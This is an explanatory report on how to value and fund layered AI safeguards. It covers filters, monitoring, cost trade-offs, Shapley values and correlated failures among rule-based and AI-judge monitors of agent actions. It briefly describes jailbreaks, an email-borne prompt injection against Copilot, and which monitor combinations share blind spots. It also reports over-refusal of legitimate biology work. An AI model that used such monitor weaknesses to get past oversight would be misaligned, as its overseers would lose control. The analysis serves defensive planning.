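# Justifying Layered AI Safeguards to Decision Makers

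## What decision makers are asked to pay for

Organizations that build or deploy AI systems use several overlapping safeguards. A safeguard is a measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system, such as a filter on what a chatbot may write or a team that closes the accounts of people who misuse it. Engineers often call each safeguard a layer, and all the layers around one system make up its stack. Every layer fails some of the time. The money for these layers has to come from a decision maker, meaning the chief executive, budget committee or board of directors with the power to approve it.

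The request for layered safeguards usually comes from a safety lead at an AI company or, in other organizations, from the chief information security officer (CISO), the executive who runs security and usually reports on it to the board. Suppose a retailer wants to offer its customers an AI assistant. The CISO asks for a filter, two analysts to watch for abuse, tighter limits on which company records the assistant can open, and an on-call team to respond when something goes wrong. An honest CISO would say that the filter stops most misuse, and would say much the same about the analysts and the limits. This request is harder to judge than one for a second warehouse, because the value of the filter and the value of the analysts depend on each other, while a second warehouse holds the same goods whatever the condition of the first.

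### An ordinary stack

The innermost layer is the model's training. Developers have people rate the model's answers and then adjust the model towards the highly rated ones, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. They also write their own attacks and train the model to refuse them. A company that rents a finished model from a developer gets this layer with it.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate and usually smaller AI systems that check what users type and what the model writes, and block whatever looks harmful. In account monitoring, analysts and software look for patterns of misuse across many requests and shut out the users responsible. Access limits restrict who may use the system and what the system may interact with. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts identity checks on customers among these limits. It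 also describes "sandboxing", which confines an AI agent (a system that takes actions as well as writing text) so that it cannot, for instance, post to the internet. If harm occurs despite these safeguards, incident response staff suspend the account or feature, find out what happened, tell the people affected and fix the weakness that allowed it.

Agents need more safeguards than chatbots do. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, point to a since-patched flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot through which a specially written email could expose a company's data without anyone clicking anything. A chatbot tricked in this way writes something misleading, whereas an agent may send files or run code. The survey's list of safeguards for agents therefore includes permission checks on each tool, human approval for some actions, a way to undo what the agent did, and logs that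 investigators can trust.

Anthropic described a full stack of this kind when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. The filters cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When a filter fires, an older, weaker model answers instead, and the user sees a notice. Vetted cybersecurity organizations get the same underlying model, under the name Mythos 5, with some of the filters lifted. Anthropic also keeps all traffic for 30 days, including traffic from business customers, so that its staff can find attacks spread over many requests.

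### What the layers cost

Computing is the easiest cost to itemize. A filter is itself a model and has to run on every exchange. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that Anthropic's first filters of this type cut the success rate of jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model past its safeguards) from 86 percent to 4.4 percent and added 23.7 percent to the cost of computing. Anthropic then built a filter that judges each answer together with the question behind it, which more than halved the number of successful attacks but needed 50 percent more computing. Engineers later reduced the cost by running a much smaller check on all traffic and passing only the suspicious exchanges to the expensive filter. The finished system adds about 1 percent to the cost of computing. These are a developer's figures for its own product, but the size of the change is hard to dismiss. A budget committee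 that rejected the filter in 2025 because of its running cost would have relied on a figure that was about twenty times too high a year later.

The cost of staff time is harder to see. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours, close to one person's working year, on 198,000 attempts to break the new filter, and found one serious weakness. Staff also have to write the rules that the filter learns from, vet customers who apply for wider access, and read the alerts. Anthropic gives no cost figure for this labour. Incident response is almost entirely a staff cost, and in a year with few incidents the team has little visible work to justify its salaries.

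Safeguards can also delay a launch or wrongly refuse users, and reducing one of these problems can worsen the other. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, accepting that this would frustrate biologists for a while. The alternative, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), was to hold the model back for weeks or months while researchers built a more precise filter. By August, Anthropic had rewritten the filter's rules with outside experts and retrained it, and in its tests the number of biology questions sent to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. People who do professional biology research or drug development still could not use Fable 5 for that work.

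Average refusal rates hide this sort of concentration. The newer filters wrongly refuse 0.05 percent of harmless queries, whereas the first version added refusals on 0.38 percent. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the technical paper behind the system, describes refusals during the first week of live traffic as "acceptable", and for most customers they surely are. Anthropic reported at launch that Fable 5's safeguards intervened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. But the product is very different for someone whose whole job falls inside the blocked area. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, illustrates the difference with test results. On a test for AI agents called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent on tasks that the safeguards diverted to the weaker model. If the combined score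 of 22.0 percent is a plain average, the safeguards diverted roughly 15 percent of the tasks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model dropped from second place to 94th.

An organization starts paying for safeguards before any filter runs, because removing dangerous material from training data is expensive. The removal can also take away useful abilities along with harmful ones. Coding skill, for example, is among the abilities customers most want from a model, and attackers want it too. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, use the term "safety tax" for everything an organization gives up to make a system safe, including lost performance. They list unwillingness to pay this tax among the general ways safety techniques fail, so on their view a budget decision can itself cause protection to fail.

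### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The practice of buying several imperfect protections is much older than AI. Defence in depth began as a military term for holding several lines one behind another, so that an attacker who breaks the first still faces the rest. Engineers borrowed the idea for dangerous industrial sites. Fire rules for nuclear power stations, for example, require operators to prevent fires, to detect and put out those that start anyway, and to keep the ability to shut the reactor down safely whatever the fire damages.

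James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error, created the best-known model of layered protection. In it, each protection is a slice of Swiss cheese, and its weaknesses are the holes. A hazard causes an accident only when the holes in every slice line up. Reason thought the holes came from mistakes by the people on the spot and from conditions that designers and managers had created long before, such as poor equipment or too few staff. An understaffed team monitoring an AI system is a hole of the second kind, and it may go unnoticed for years. Reason also warned that real holes, unlike those in cheese, keep opening, closing and moving. His model was widely adopted in aviation and health care.

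AI researchers adopted layered safeguards late. Dung and Mai describe an earlier habit of looking for *the* solution to making AI safe, a single technique dependable enough to use alone. They now see layering as the more prominent way of thinking, and they cite Google DeepMind's safety plans for misuse and OpenAI's published safety principles as examples. Layering is attractive because ten techniques that each fail one time in ten would all fail together only once in ten billion cases, although this makes the large assumption that their failures are independent.

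The other reason for the change is that no single technique has proved good enough. Bengio and colleagues conclude in the 2026 report that technical safeguards do not reliably prevent harmful behaviour in all contexts, and that developers still cannot fully stop their models from doing even well-known and plainly harmful things. They compare the layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, none of which is fully effective alone but which together cut infections substantially. A few months earlier, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reported that skilled attackers given ten tries got past a model's safeguards about half the time. That rate had been falling, and it describes models from mid-2025 and earlier.

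Filters have improved since. When Anthropic released Fable 5, outside testers had spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many different requests. The UK AI Security Institute, however, had made progress towards one in a short test. Anthropic wrote that preventing such jailbreaks completely is probably impossible, and that it aims to make them slow and costly enough for its staff to catch them before anyone uses them at scale. So even Anthropic, which makes one of the strongest filters available, defends it partly by pointing to another layer, monitoring, which a customer could easily mistake for an optional extra.

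### Who decides, and what they ask

In a small company, the chief executive may approve the whole stack in one conversation. Larger organizations split the decision. Under NVIDIA's framework for AI risk, as Bengio and colleagues summarize it, engineering teams document low-risk models, a business unit leader must approve those at the second-highest risk level, and those at the highest level go to an independent committee. Other developers have internal review panels, ethics boards or trusts. These bodies approve models, and someone else may control the budget, but a committee that can delay a release until a safeguard exists has considerable influence over whether the company pays for it.

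Whoever holds the money tends to ask the same few things. What does this item buy? Could we drop it? When is it enough?

Finance departments like to judge what an item buys by its effect on expected annual loss, which is the average yearly loss with each possible loss weighted by its probability. A hypothetical company has a one-in-twenty chance each year of an incident that costs $2 million, and an even chance of one that costs $100,000. Its expected annual loss is $100,000 plus $50,000, or $150,000. A safeguard that halves both chances saves $75,000 a year on average, and the decision maker can compare that with its price. However, how far a safeguard lowers the chances depends on which other safeguards are already running.

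Whether the organization has done enough depends on residual risk, the risk that remains with all safeguards in place. Residual risk is never zero, so somebody has to accept it. A safety case can support that decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The safety frameworks that leading AI developers publish commonly require either a safety case or an analysis of residual risk, but in practice the organization itself decides what is enough. Bengio and colleagues found that the frameworks, unlike the nuclear and aviation industries, typically set no explicit numerical limit on risk, and that no established mechanism exists for checking a developer's decision to accept a risk before release.

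"Could we drop it?" causes the most trouble of these questions, though it sounds the simplest. A year after the CISO's request, the retailer's filter has blocked thousands of abusive messages, and the two analysts have found three cases that it missed. A finance director who looks at the analysts' salaries and the three cases will reasonably wonder whether the company needs the analysts, since the filter already catches most of what they would otherwise have found. The same director could also argue that the filter is unnecessary because the analysts would have noticed many of the abusive messages anyway.

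A safeguard can also look useless because other routes remain open. Suppose the retailer's assistant runs on its website and in its phone app, and neither has a filter. If the company filters only one of them, determined abusers move to the other and the losses hardly change. Each filter therefore fails a cost-benefit test on its own, and a committee that considers the two proposals separately can reject both even if its calculations are correct.

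AI developers face a version of this on a larger scale. Bengio and colleagues note that some companies judge a new model by its marginal risk, meaning how much it adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. If a competitor's model will already give a dangerous answer, a safeguard that stops one's own model from giving it seems to prevent very little, and the competitor can reason the same way.

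## How a safeguard's value depends on the others

The finance director who is considering whether to drop the retailer's analysts wants a single figure for their value. That figure depends on which other safeguards will be running. An example with round numbers shows how much it can change.

Suppose an organization expects to lose $100 million a year through its AI system if it has no safeguards. It can buy three safeguards, A, B and C, with miss rates (the share of harmful cases each fails to stop) of 20, 30 and 40 percent. A harmful case must get past all three to cause a loss. If the safeguards fail independently, a case that gets past A is no more likely than any other to get past B. This assumption is optimistic, because real safeguards tend to miss some of the same cases. Under it, the joint miss rate, the share of cases that the whole stack fails to stop, is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.024.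 This leaves an expected annual loss of $2.4 million, so the stack is worth $97.6 million a year.

A's share of that depends on whether B and C are also in place. If A were the only safeguard, it would stop 80 percent of the losses, so it would be worth $80 million. If the organization has all three and removes only A, the other two let through 0.3 × 0.4, or 12 percent, and the loss rises from $2.4 million to $12 million. Measured this way, A is worth $9.6 million. Both figures are correct, but the second is much smaller because B and C would stop 88 percent of the cases that A now catches.

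B is worth $70 million on its own and has a value on removal of $5.6 million. For C, the figures are $60 million and $3.6 million. The values of the safeguards on their own add up to $210 million, more than twice the loss they could prevent. The values on removal add up to $18.8 million, less than a fifth of what the stack is worth. A vendor will naturally quote the higher figures, and a manager looking for savings will find the lower ones more convincing.

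If A costs $10 million a year, B $6 million and C $4 million, each costs $0.4 million more than its value on removal. A committee that reviews each safeguard separately, assuming the other two stay, would correctly calculate that cutting it saves a net $0.4 million, and so would cut all three. Cutting all three saves $20 million in costs but adds $97.6 million in losses, which leaves the organization $77.6 million worse off.

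| Safeguards kept | Yearly cost ($m) | Remaining loss ($m) | Total ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 20 | 2.4 | 22.4 |
| A and B | 16 | 6 | 22 |
| A and C | 14 | 8 | 22 |
| B and C | 10 | 12 | 22 |
| A | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 6 | 30 | 36 |
| C | 4 | 40 | 44 |
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The committee was wrong to make all three cuts at once, because the figure for each safeguard was valid only if the other two stayed. Once C is removed, removing B as well would raise the annual loss from $6 million to $20 million. B is then worth $14 million a year and still costs only $6 million, so a committee that recalculated after every cut would stop after the first.

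Even that one cut is hard to defend in practice. If B missed 32 percent of cases instead of 30 percent, A's value on removal would be $10.24 million, and A would pass the test instead of failing it. Few organizations could estimate B's accuracy precisely enough to tell the difference. An organization with a firm limit on the loss it will tolerate might also pay the extra $0.4 million for the full stack, since every pair of safeguards leaves at least $6 million of expected loss.

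### Substitutes and complements

A, B and C are substitutes, meaning that having one lowers the value of the others. With a different layout, two safeguards can be complements, so that having one raises the value of the other.

Suppose an attacker can cause the same $100 million loss by any of three routes and, like the abusers of the retailer's website and phone app, uses whichever is open. The organization can close each route completely with its own safeguard. The first two safeguards it adds prevent no loss because a route is still open, and the third prevents the full $100 million. Each safeguard is therefore worth nothing alone, but removing any one from the full stack would bring back the $100 million loss. If each safeguard is valued by the loss its removal would cause, the values add up to $300 million, three times what the stack is worth.

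Judging each safeguard separately now causes the opposite mistakes. A committee would reject all three proposals, just as it would reject the retailer's two filters. Once the organization owns all three safeguards, a committee that relies on value on removal would renew each one at any price below $100 million. It could pay $290 million a year to prevent a $100 million loss.

A pair of gloves is the standard illustration of complements. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) gives an example in which some traders own a left glove and others a right one. A pair sells for $1, but a single glove is worthless. Detection and response are often complements in the same way, because alerts prevent no loss unless someone acts on them, and an on-call team has nothing to respond to without alerts.

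How safeguards are arranged matters more than what type of product they are. A firewall and an intrusion detection system can be substitutes or complements, depending on how a company configures them. A model in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) shows that one stack can also contain several relationships at once. Its rates are illustrative, not measurements of a real product. When a user types an instruction meant to override the assistant's rules, the AI model refuses 60 percent of the time, a filter on incoming text catches 70 percent and a filter on answers catches 50 percent. With all three in place, 6 percent of these attacks succeed. Removing the incoming filter would raise that to 20 percent.

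The incoming filter, however, is nearly useless against instructions hidden in a document that the assistant retrieves, because the document doesn't pass through the filter. Adding it lowers the success rate of those attacks only from 80 to 76 percent. Requests for files that the user has no right to see get past the model and both filters every time. Only an access check on each document stops them, and 2 percent still succeed. Because no other safeguard affects these requests, the access check lowers their success rate by 98 percentage points whether it is used alone or with the others. The incoming filter's value therefore depends on the type of harm as well as on the other safeguards.

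The model also includes wrongful refusals of legitimate users' requests. The two filters together wrongly block 4.9 percent of harmless requests, about as many as two filters with error rates of 2.5 percent each would block. Wrongful refusals nearly add up across filters, while each additional substitute brings less benefit. The last filter in a long row may therefore add only a small fraction of the benefit it would provide alone, while still adding almost all of its wrongful refusals.

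### Weakest-link models

Economists studied the separate-routes problem long before anyone applied it to AI, through public goods such as flood protection, which benefit everyone regardless of who pays. They usually assumed that the amount of protection equals the sum of what people contribute. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, worked out two alternatives: the weakest-link rule, where the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, and the best-shot rule, where only the largest contribution counts.

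In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian applied these rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, every builder's work adds to it (total effort). If attackers climb over at the lowest point, safety depends on the height of that point (weakest link). If the city has several walls and only the highest matters, safety depends on the height of that wall (best shot).

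Safeguards on separate routes form a weakest-link system. Suppose A, B and C each guard one route, with the same miss rates as before. An attacker who knows those rates and has one attempt picks C's route, so the expected loss is $40 million. Making A perfect would save nothing. Lowering C's miss rate from 40 to 30 percent would save $10 million, but further savings would require improving B and C together. If all three safeguards were on a single path, the organization could work on whichever was cheapest to improve.

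This makes weakest-link systems more expensive to protect. Suppose that one more unit of protection costs $10 million from A's team, $6 million from B's and $4 million from C's. Under total effort the organization buys the unit from C's team for $4 million, but under the weakest-link rule it has to buy one from every team, for $20 million. Varian therefore finds that even a perfectly coordinated group should accept a lower chance of success in a weakest-link system. The system also becomes less reliable as the number of contributors grows, such as when a company opens a fourth route to its assistant, because a larger group is more likely to include somebody for whom protection is very expensive.

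Both economists analyzed people who decide separately, as departments do when each funds its own safeguards. Varian shows that under total effort, the party with the most to gain per dollar does all the work and the others free ride. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody benefits from doing more than the least willing party, but nobody can rely on a stronger party to make up for doing less. Hirshleifer concluded that underspending is milder under the weakest-link rule than in the ordinary case, and worse under the best-shot rule. Departments with overlapping safeguards therefore have more reason to leave the spending to each other than departments that each guard a separate entrance.

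*The Weakest Link Fallacy*, an essay on computer security, rejects the saying that a system is only as secure as its weakest link, arguing that properly designed systems are over-engineered like aeroplanes and never built as a chain. This describes three safeguards on one path well, but it doesn't fit three routes with one safeguard each. The essay itself mentions a householder whose front door was locked tight while the burglar came in at the back, and a second lock on the front door would not have helped. Whoever prepares a budget request needs to find out which harmful cases pass through which safeguards before putting a value on any of them.

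### Sharing out the credit

The teams that run A, B and C may want to know how much of the $97.6 million each safeguard saved. The safeguards' Shapley values add up to that amount, unlike the values they have alone or on removal. A safeguard's Shapley value is the average amount by which it lowers the loss when the safeguards are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

| Order of adding | A ($m) | B ($m) | C ($m) |
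|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 80 | 14 | 3.6 |
| A, C, B | 80 | 5.6 | 12 |
| B, A, C | 24 | 70 | 3.6 |
| B, C, A | 9.6 | 70 | 18 |
| C, A, B | 32 | 5.6 | 60 |
| C, B, A | 9.6 | 28 | 60 |
| Average | 39.2 | 32.2 | 26.2 |

Every row adds up to $97.6 million, so the averages do too. On the separate routes, only the last safeguard added prevents any loss. Each safeguard is last in a third of the orders, so each averages $33.3 million.

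For safeguards that fail independently on one path there is a shortcut, which follows from a formula in Wei and Wei (2025), *An Anchor-and-Propagate Scheme for Certified O(n^2) Computation of Shapley Vectors*. Write a, b and c for the shares of cases that A, B and C catch, here 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. A's share of the credit is

$100 million × a × (1 − (b + c)/2 + bc/3).

The term in brackets equals 0.49, the average proportion of cases that no other safeguard has stopped when A is added. A catches 80 percent of these cases, which gives $39.2 million.

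The Shapley value has a good claim to be fair. The shares add up to exactly the total, safeguards that contribute equally get equal shares, and a safeguard that never contributes gets nothing. If an organization calculates shares separately for two kinds of loss, such as fraud and data theft, each safeguard's two shares add up to its share for both losses combined. Shapley proved that no other method meets all four conditions.

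A fair share can still change for reasons outside a team's control. Wei and Wei give the example of a web server, a database server and a sensor, whose chances of compromise are one half, one third and one sixth. They divide the probability that an attacker compromises at least one device among the three. When the database server's chance rises to one half, the sensor's share falls from 0.106 to 0.097, although the sensor is as vulnerable as before. Similarly, if engineers lowered safeguard B's miss rate from 30 to 10 percent, C's credit would drop from $26.2 million to $23.4 million, and a manager who tied bonuses to these shares could expect C's team to object.

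The Shapley value is well suited to dividing a bill. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) applies it to parties whose security depends on one another and who save money by not duplicating work. In one special case, it splits the saving on each connection equally between the two parties it links. In general, there is no fast way to calculate it exactly for large groups unless P equals NP, which most computer scientists doubt. For three business units that share one stack, the calculation covers only the six orders in which they could join.

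### Importance measures from nuclear power

Nuclear engineers have to rank far more components than any AI stack contains, and they have developed measures for doing so. *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983), a report for the US nuclear regulator, defines two. Risk achievement worth is the risk without an item divided by the risk with it. Removing A raises the expected loss from $2.4 million to $12 million, so its risk achievement worth is 5, compared with 3.3 for B and 2.5 for C. The report recommends this measure for deciding which features most need maintenance and reliability checks. Risk reduction worth is how much the risk would fall if the item were perfect, and it helps in choosing what to improve. *Two Measures of Risk Importance and Their Application* (Vesely and Davis, 1985) adds inspections and the refitting of existing plants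 to the list of uses.

A third measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, is the share of the current risk that involves the item's failure. On a single path, harm gets through only when A, B and C all miss it, so each scores 100 percent. Equal scores don't help rank the safeguards, but they show that making any one of them perfect would remove the entire remaining loss of $2.4 million a year. No upgrade to a single safeguard can therefore be worth more than that per year while the other two stay in place. The scores differ when there are several paths. If $8 million of a remaining $10 million loss comes through the website, a filter that all website traffic must pass scores 80 percent.

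Risk achievement worth can mislead a budget committee because it is a ratio. Safeguard A scores 5 whether it is one of three safeguards or the only one. Removing it would add $9.6 million to the loss if the other two were present, but $80 million if it were the only one, raising the loss from $20 million to $100 million. The added loss equals the score minus one, multiplied by the loss that remains with A in place. With all three safeguards, that is 4 × $2.4 million, or $9.6 million. If perfect safeguards cover separate routes, the remaining loss is zero, and neither risk achievement worth nor Fussell-Vesely importance is defined.

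The regulator's own advisers expressed reservations about ranking by such scores in a letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000). Under one rule cited in the letter, a component belongs in the "high" category if its Fussell-Vesely importance exceeds 0.005 and its risk achievement worth exceeds 2. A, B and C, the three safeguards that the line-by-line committee would cut, all qualify. The advisers called the choice of measure somewhat arbitrary and noted that other plants used different thresholds. They also warned that a group of components may matter a great deal even if no single member does. They thought it best to make decisions by calculating the total risk under each option, and to use importance measures where that calculation is difficult.

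Cheok, Parry and Sherry (1998) pointed out in *Use of importance measures in risk-informed regulatory applications* that there is no simple relationship between the scores of single components and the score of a group. The three-safeguard example is an exception only because its safeguards fail independently and share one path. Removing all three multiplies the loss by about 42, which is the product of their separate scores.

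### Matching the measure to the decision

Each measure suits a different budget question.

| Measure | A, B and C on one path | Each safeguard on separate routes | Budget question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alone | $80m, $70m, $60m | $0 | If we have nothing, what would this one item save? |
| Value on removal | $9.6m, $5.6m, $3.6m | $100m | What do we lose if we cut only this item? |
| Shapley value | $39.2m, $32.2m, $26.2m | $33.3m | How do we divide credit or costs? |
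| Risk achievement worth | 5, 3.3, 2.5 | Undefined | Which items must we keep in working order? |
| Fussell-Vesely importance | 100% each | Undefined | Where could an improvement reduce the remaining loss? |

The Shapley value is probably the easiest of these to misuse, because its shares add up to the worth of the stack, so each share looks like the most one should pay for that safeguard. Suppose C's price rises from $4 million to $20 million. Its share of the credit is $26.2 million, so it still appears to be worth buying. Yet dropping C would add only $3.6 million in losses, and the organization would be $16.4 million better off without it. C's share is so large because C comes first in a third of the orders, and each of those counts the $60 million it would save an organization with no other safeguards, although this organization already has A and B.

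Statisticians have the same problem when deciding which variables to keep in a predictive model. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why a variable's importance should depend on every possible smaller model, and notes that it is hard to say what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, separate measuring contribution from finding redundancy. In their example, each of three variables equals the one before it plus random noise, and only the last directly affects the outcome. Someone who knows the last variable learns nothing more about the outcome from the other two, but those two still receive well over a third of the total credit.

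Shapley's gloves are an even starker example. With one left glove and two right gloves, the owner of each right glove gets about 17 cents of the dollar. Yet a right glove is worth nothing alone, and removing one loses nothing because there is a spare. The same is true if the left glove is a response team and the right gloves are two detection tools that raise the same alerts. The company can drop either tool without loss, despite its positive share, but dropping both makes the response team useless.

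Zheng and Raskutti propose using an item's smallest contribution across all orders instead of its average. For A, B and C, this gives the value on removal, so a committee that applied it to all three at once would again cut the whole stack. For the safeguards on separate routes, it gives zero, although removing any of them costs $100 million. Zheng and Raskutti's proof that the minimum identifies redundant items assumes that an item that adds nothing to a small set also adds nothing to a larger one, which is not true of complements. A committee can avoid this problem by comparing whole sets, as in the table of eight options for A, B and C. Ten safeguards make 1,024 sets, which a spreadsheet can handle if somebody has measured how the safeguards perform together.

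## When safeguards fail together

Researchers rarely make that measurement, and a company with a budget deadline is even less likely to. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, report that writers on language model security routinely recommended stacking safeguards without measuring whether any two of them fail on different inputs. A safety lead usually has a miss rate for each safeguard from a test of that safeguard alone. The obvious way to estimate the miss rate of the whole stack is to multiply these rates together.

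Multiplying safeguards' miss rates to get a combined rate assumes that the safeguards fail independently. On that assumption, two safeguards that each miss 10 percent of harmful cases together miss 1 percent, and a third like them brings this down to 0.1 percent. The calculation is persuasive because it turns mediocre figures into an impressive one. A sceptical finance director can check all the input figures, find them correct, and still overlook the assumption, which is not listed among them.

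The claim behind layering is arithmetic, as Darapaneni and colleagues observe, so one can correct it where independence fails. For two safeguards that see the same cases, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the exact formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the separate miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if the safeguards fail independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same cases. For two safeguards that each miss 10 percent, a correlation of only 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate, from 1 to 1.9 percent. A correlation of 0.4 raises it to 4.6 percent. The second safeguard still stops some of what the first lets through, but much less than multiplying the two miss rates would suggest.

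In the $100 million example, suppose that C misses every case that B misses, plus some others, while A's misses remain independent of both. The expected loss with all three in place is then $6 million instead of $2.4 million. A and B alone would also leave $6 million, so C adds no value, although it stops 60 percent of cases when tested alone and costs $4 million a year. Without A, B and C would let through 30 percent of cases instead of 12 percent, so A's value on removal rises from $9.6 million to $24 million. An organization that wrongly assumes independence will therefore overvalue safeguards that miss the same cases and undervalue the one that fails independently.

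### Why safeguards miss the same cases

Some harmful cases are hard for any safeguard to catch. Suppose that nine in ten harmful cases are easy and one in ten is hard. Two safeguards each miss 5 percent of the easy cases and 55 percent of the hard ones, so each misses 10 percent overall. Even if the safeguards have nothing in common and their misses are independent within each group, both miss 3.25 percent of harmful cases. That is more than three times the 1 percent obtained by multiplying their overall miss rates, and over nine-tenths of the cases that both miss are hard ones.

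Software engineers met this problem in the 1980s, when they hoped to make critical programs reliable by having separate teams write the same program. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, credit Eckhardt and Lee with showing that even independently developed versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain that if one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely to have failed too. In this model, the joint failure rate is the product of the individual failure rates plus the variance of difficulty across inputs. Variance is never negative, so multiplying the rates underestimates joint failure unless every input is equally hard. In the example of easy and hard cases,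 the product is 1 percent and the variance adds 2.25 percentage points.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million test cases to see whether they failed independently. Littlewood and colleagues recount that the versions failed together far too often for their failures to be independent. Yet systems that combined three versions, and worked as long as two of them were right, were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some of these systems were still less reliable than some single versions, so we can infer little from the average about any particular stack of safeguards.

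Littlewood and Miller then asked what happens when the teams have to use different methods. The fewer inputs that are hard for both methods, the less often the versions fail together. If one method's hard inputs are the other's easy ones, the pair can fail together less often than multiplying their separate failure rates would predict. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming this in a real application. They also warn managers against choosing a method only because it is different. If it is much less reliable, two versions built with the better method may fail together less often than a mixed pair.

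Shared components are a more familiar cause of safeguards failing together. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* (OscarD, 2025) describes a security system whose alarms, cameras and digital locks all depend on one power supply. A company could create the same weakness by running its filter and its abuse monitoring on the same AI model.

Reliability engineers account for shared causes of failure with the beta factor, the fraction of a component's failures whose cause also disables its backups. If two safeguards each miss 10 percent of cases and the beta factor is 0.1, one percentage point of those misses is common to both. The other nine points are independent and multiply to 0.81 percent, so the pair misses about 1.8 percent of cases. Adding more safeguards of the same kind can't reduce this below 1 percent. Ten of them would still miss about one case in a hundred, rather than the one in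 ten billion expected if all their failures were independent.

AI safeguards trained on shared data can also have the same blind spots. In *CivicShield*, Patil (2026) proposes a seven-layer defence for government chatbots in which several AI models check one another, but concedes that models trained on similar data may fail together. A buyer can't easily rule this out by choosing different suppliers, because their models may have been trained on much of the same text.

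An attacker can make safeguards fail together more often by looking for what the safeguards have in common. A test on a fixed set of cases doesn't measure this effect, which is a serious limitation of the most detailed measurement available.

### Rules and AI judges compared

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often safeguards for AI agents miss the same cases. Each safeguard read the text of an agent's proposed action and gave a verdict before the action ran. One safeguard was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text. The other four were AI judges, which are general-purpose chat models instructed to assess the action. Three were from Anthropic and one was from OpenAI. Yang used 1,119 labelled actions and calculated miss rates from the 560 that the safeguards should have blocked.

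The rules missed 13.4 percent of the actions and one of the judges missed 10.5 percent. If their misses were independent, both would miss 1.4 percent, and they actually both missed 1.3 percent. Two judges that each missed 10.5 percent should both have missed 1.1 percent by the same calculation, but they both missed 5.2 percent. Each of these judges missed 59 actions, and 29 of those, about half, also got past the other judge. The rules missed only 7 of the 59 actions that got past the judge they were paired with.

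If these rates applied to the $100 million loss, an organization with one judge would expect to lose about $10.5 million a year. Adding the second judge would save about $5 million. Adding the rules instead would save about $9 million, although they are the less accurate safeguard.

Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(geometric mean of the separate miss rates)

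The geometric mean of two rates is the square root of their product, and ln is the natural logarithm. For the two judges, dividing ln(0.052), or −2.96, by ln(0.105), or −2.25, gives about 1.3 layers. The rules and the judge score about 2.1, close to the 2 expected from independent safeguards. Safeguards that overlap completely score 1 if they are equally accurate and more if they aren't, so Yang reports the complete-overlap score next to each result as the minimum.

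The three Anthropic judges together amounted to only about 1.5 layers. Using a judge from another company barely helped. When Yang paired a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek with each of the others, the pairs amounted to between about 1.3 and 1.4 layers.

The most important finding for budgets is that upgrading the rule layer did not help it catch more of the harmful actions that the judges missed. Yang added a pack of rules for cloud services, which cut the layer's own miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 percent. (The starting figure differs from the earlier 13.4 percent because it counts referrals to a human as misses.) For each of the four possible sets of three judges, Yang then counted the harmful actions that all three judges missed but the rule layer caught. The four counts added up to 86 both before and after the upgrade.

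| Addition to three judges | Its own miss rate | Extra catches if a referral is a miss | Extra catches if a referral is a catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 13.9% | 86 | 31 |
| Rule layer with the upgrade | 11.1% | 86 | 31 |
| Fourth judge | 13.3% | 22 | 21 |
| List of 50 forbidden patterns | 85.7% | 9 | 2 |

Nearly all of the improvement came on one set of test actions, where the four judges already caught everything that the new rules caught. If the rates applied to the $100 million loss, the upgrade would save $2.8 million a year for an organization whose only safeguard was the rule layer, but nothing for one that also ran three judges. The vendor could truthfully show both organizations the same 20 percent improvement. Yang cautions that this was a single pack with fewer than twenty newly caught actions, so other upgrades may do better. But it is enough to show that a safeguard's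 own miss rate is the wrong figure for deciding what to add to a stack.

A layer that works differently from its partner also has to catch enough harmful actions. The rule layer missed 52.9 percent of 87 harmful actions involving cloud services and other infrastructure, which the ordinary rules were not designed to cover. Even if its misses were fully independent of its partner's, such a layer would let through about half of the harmful actions its partner missed.

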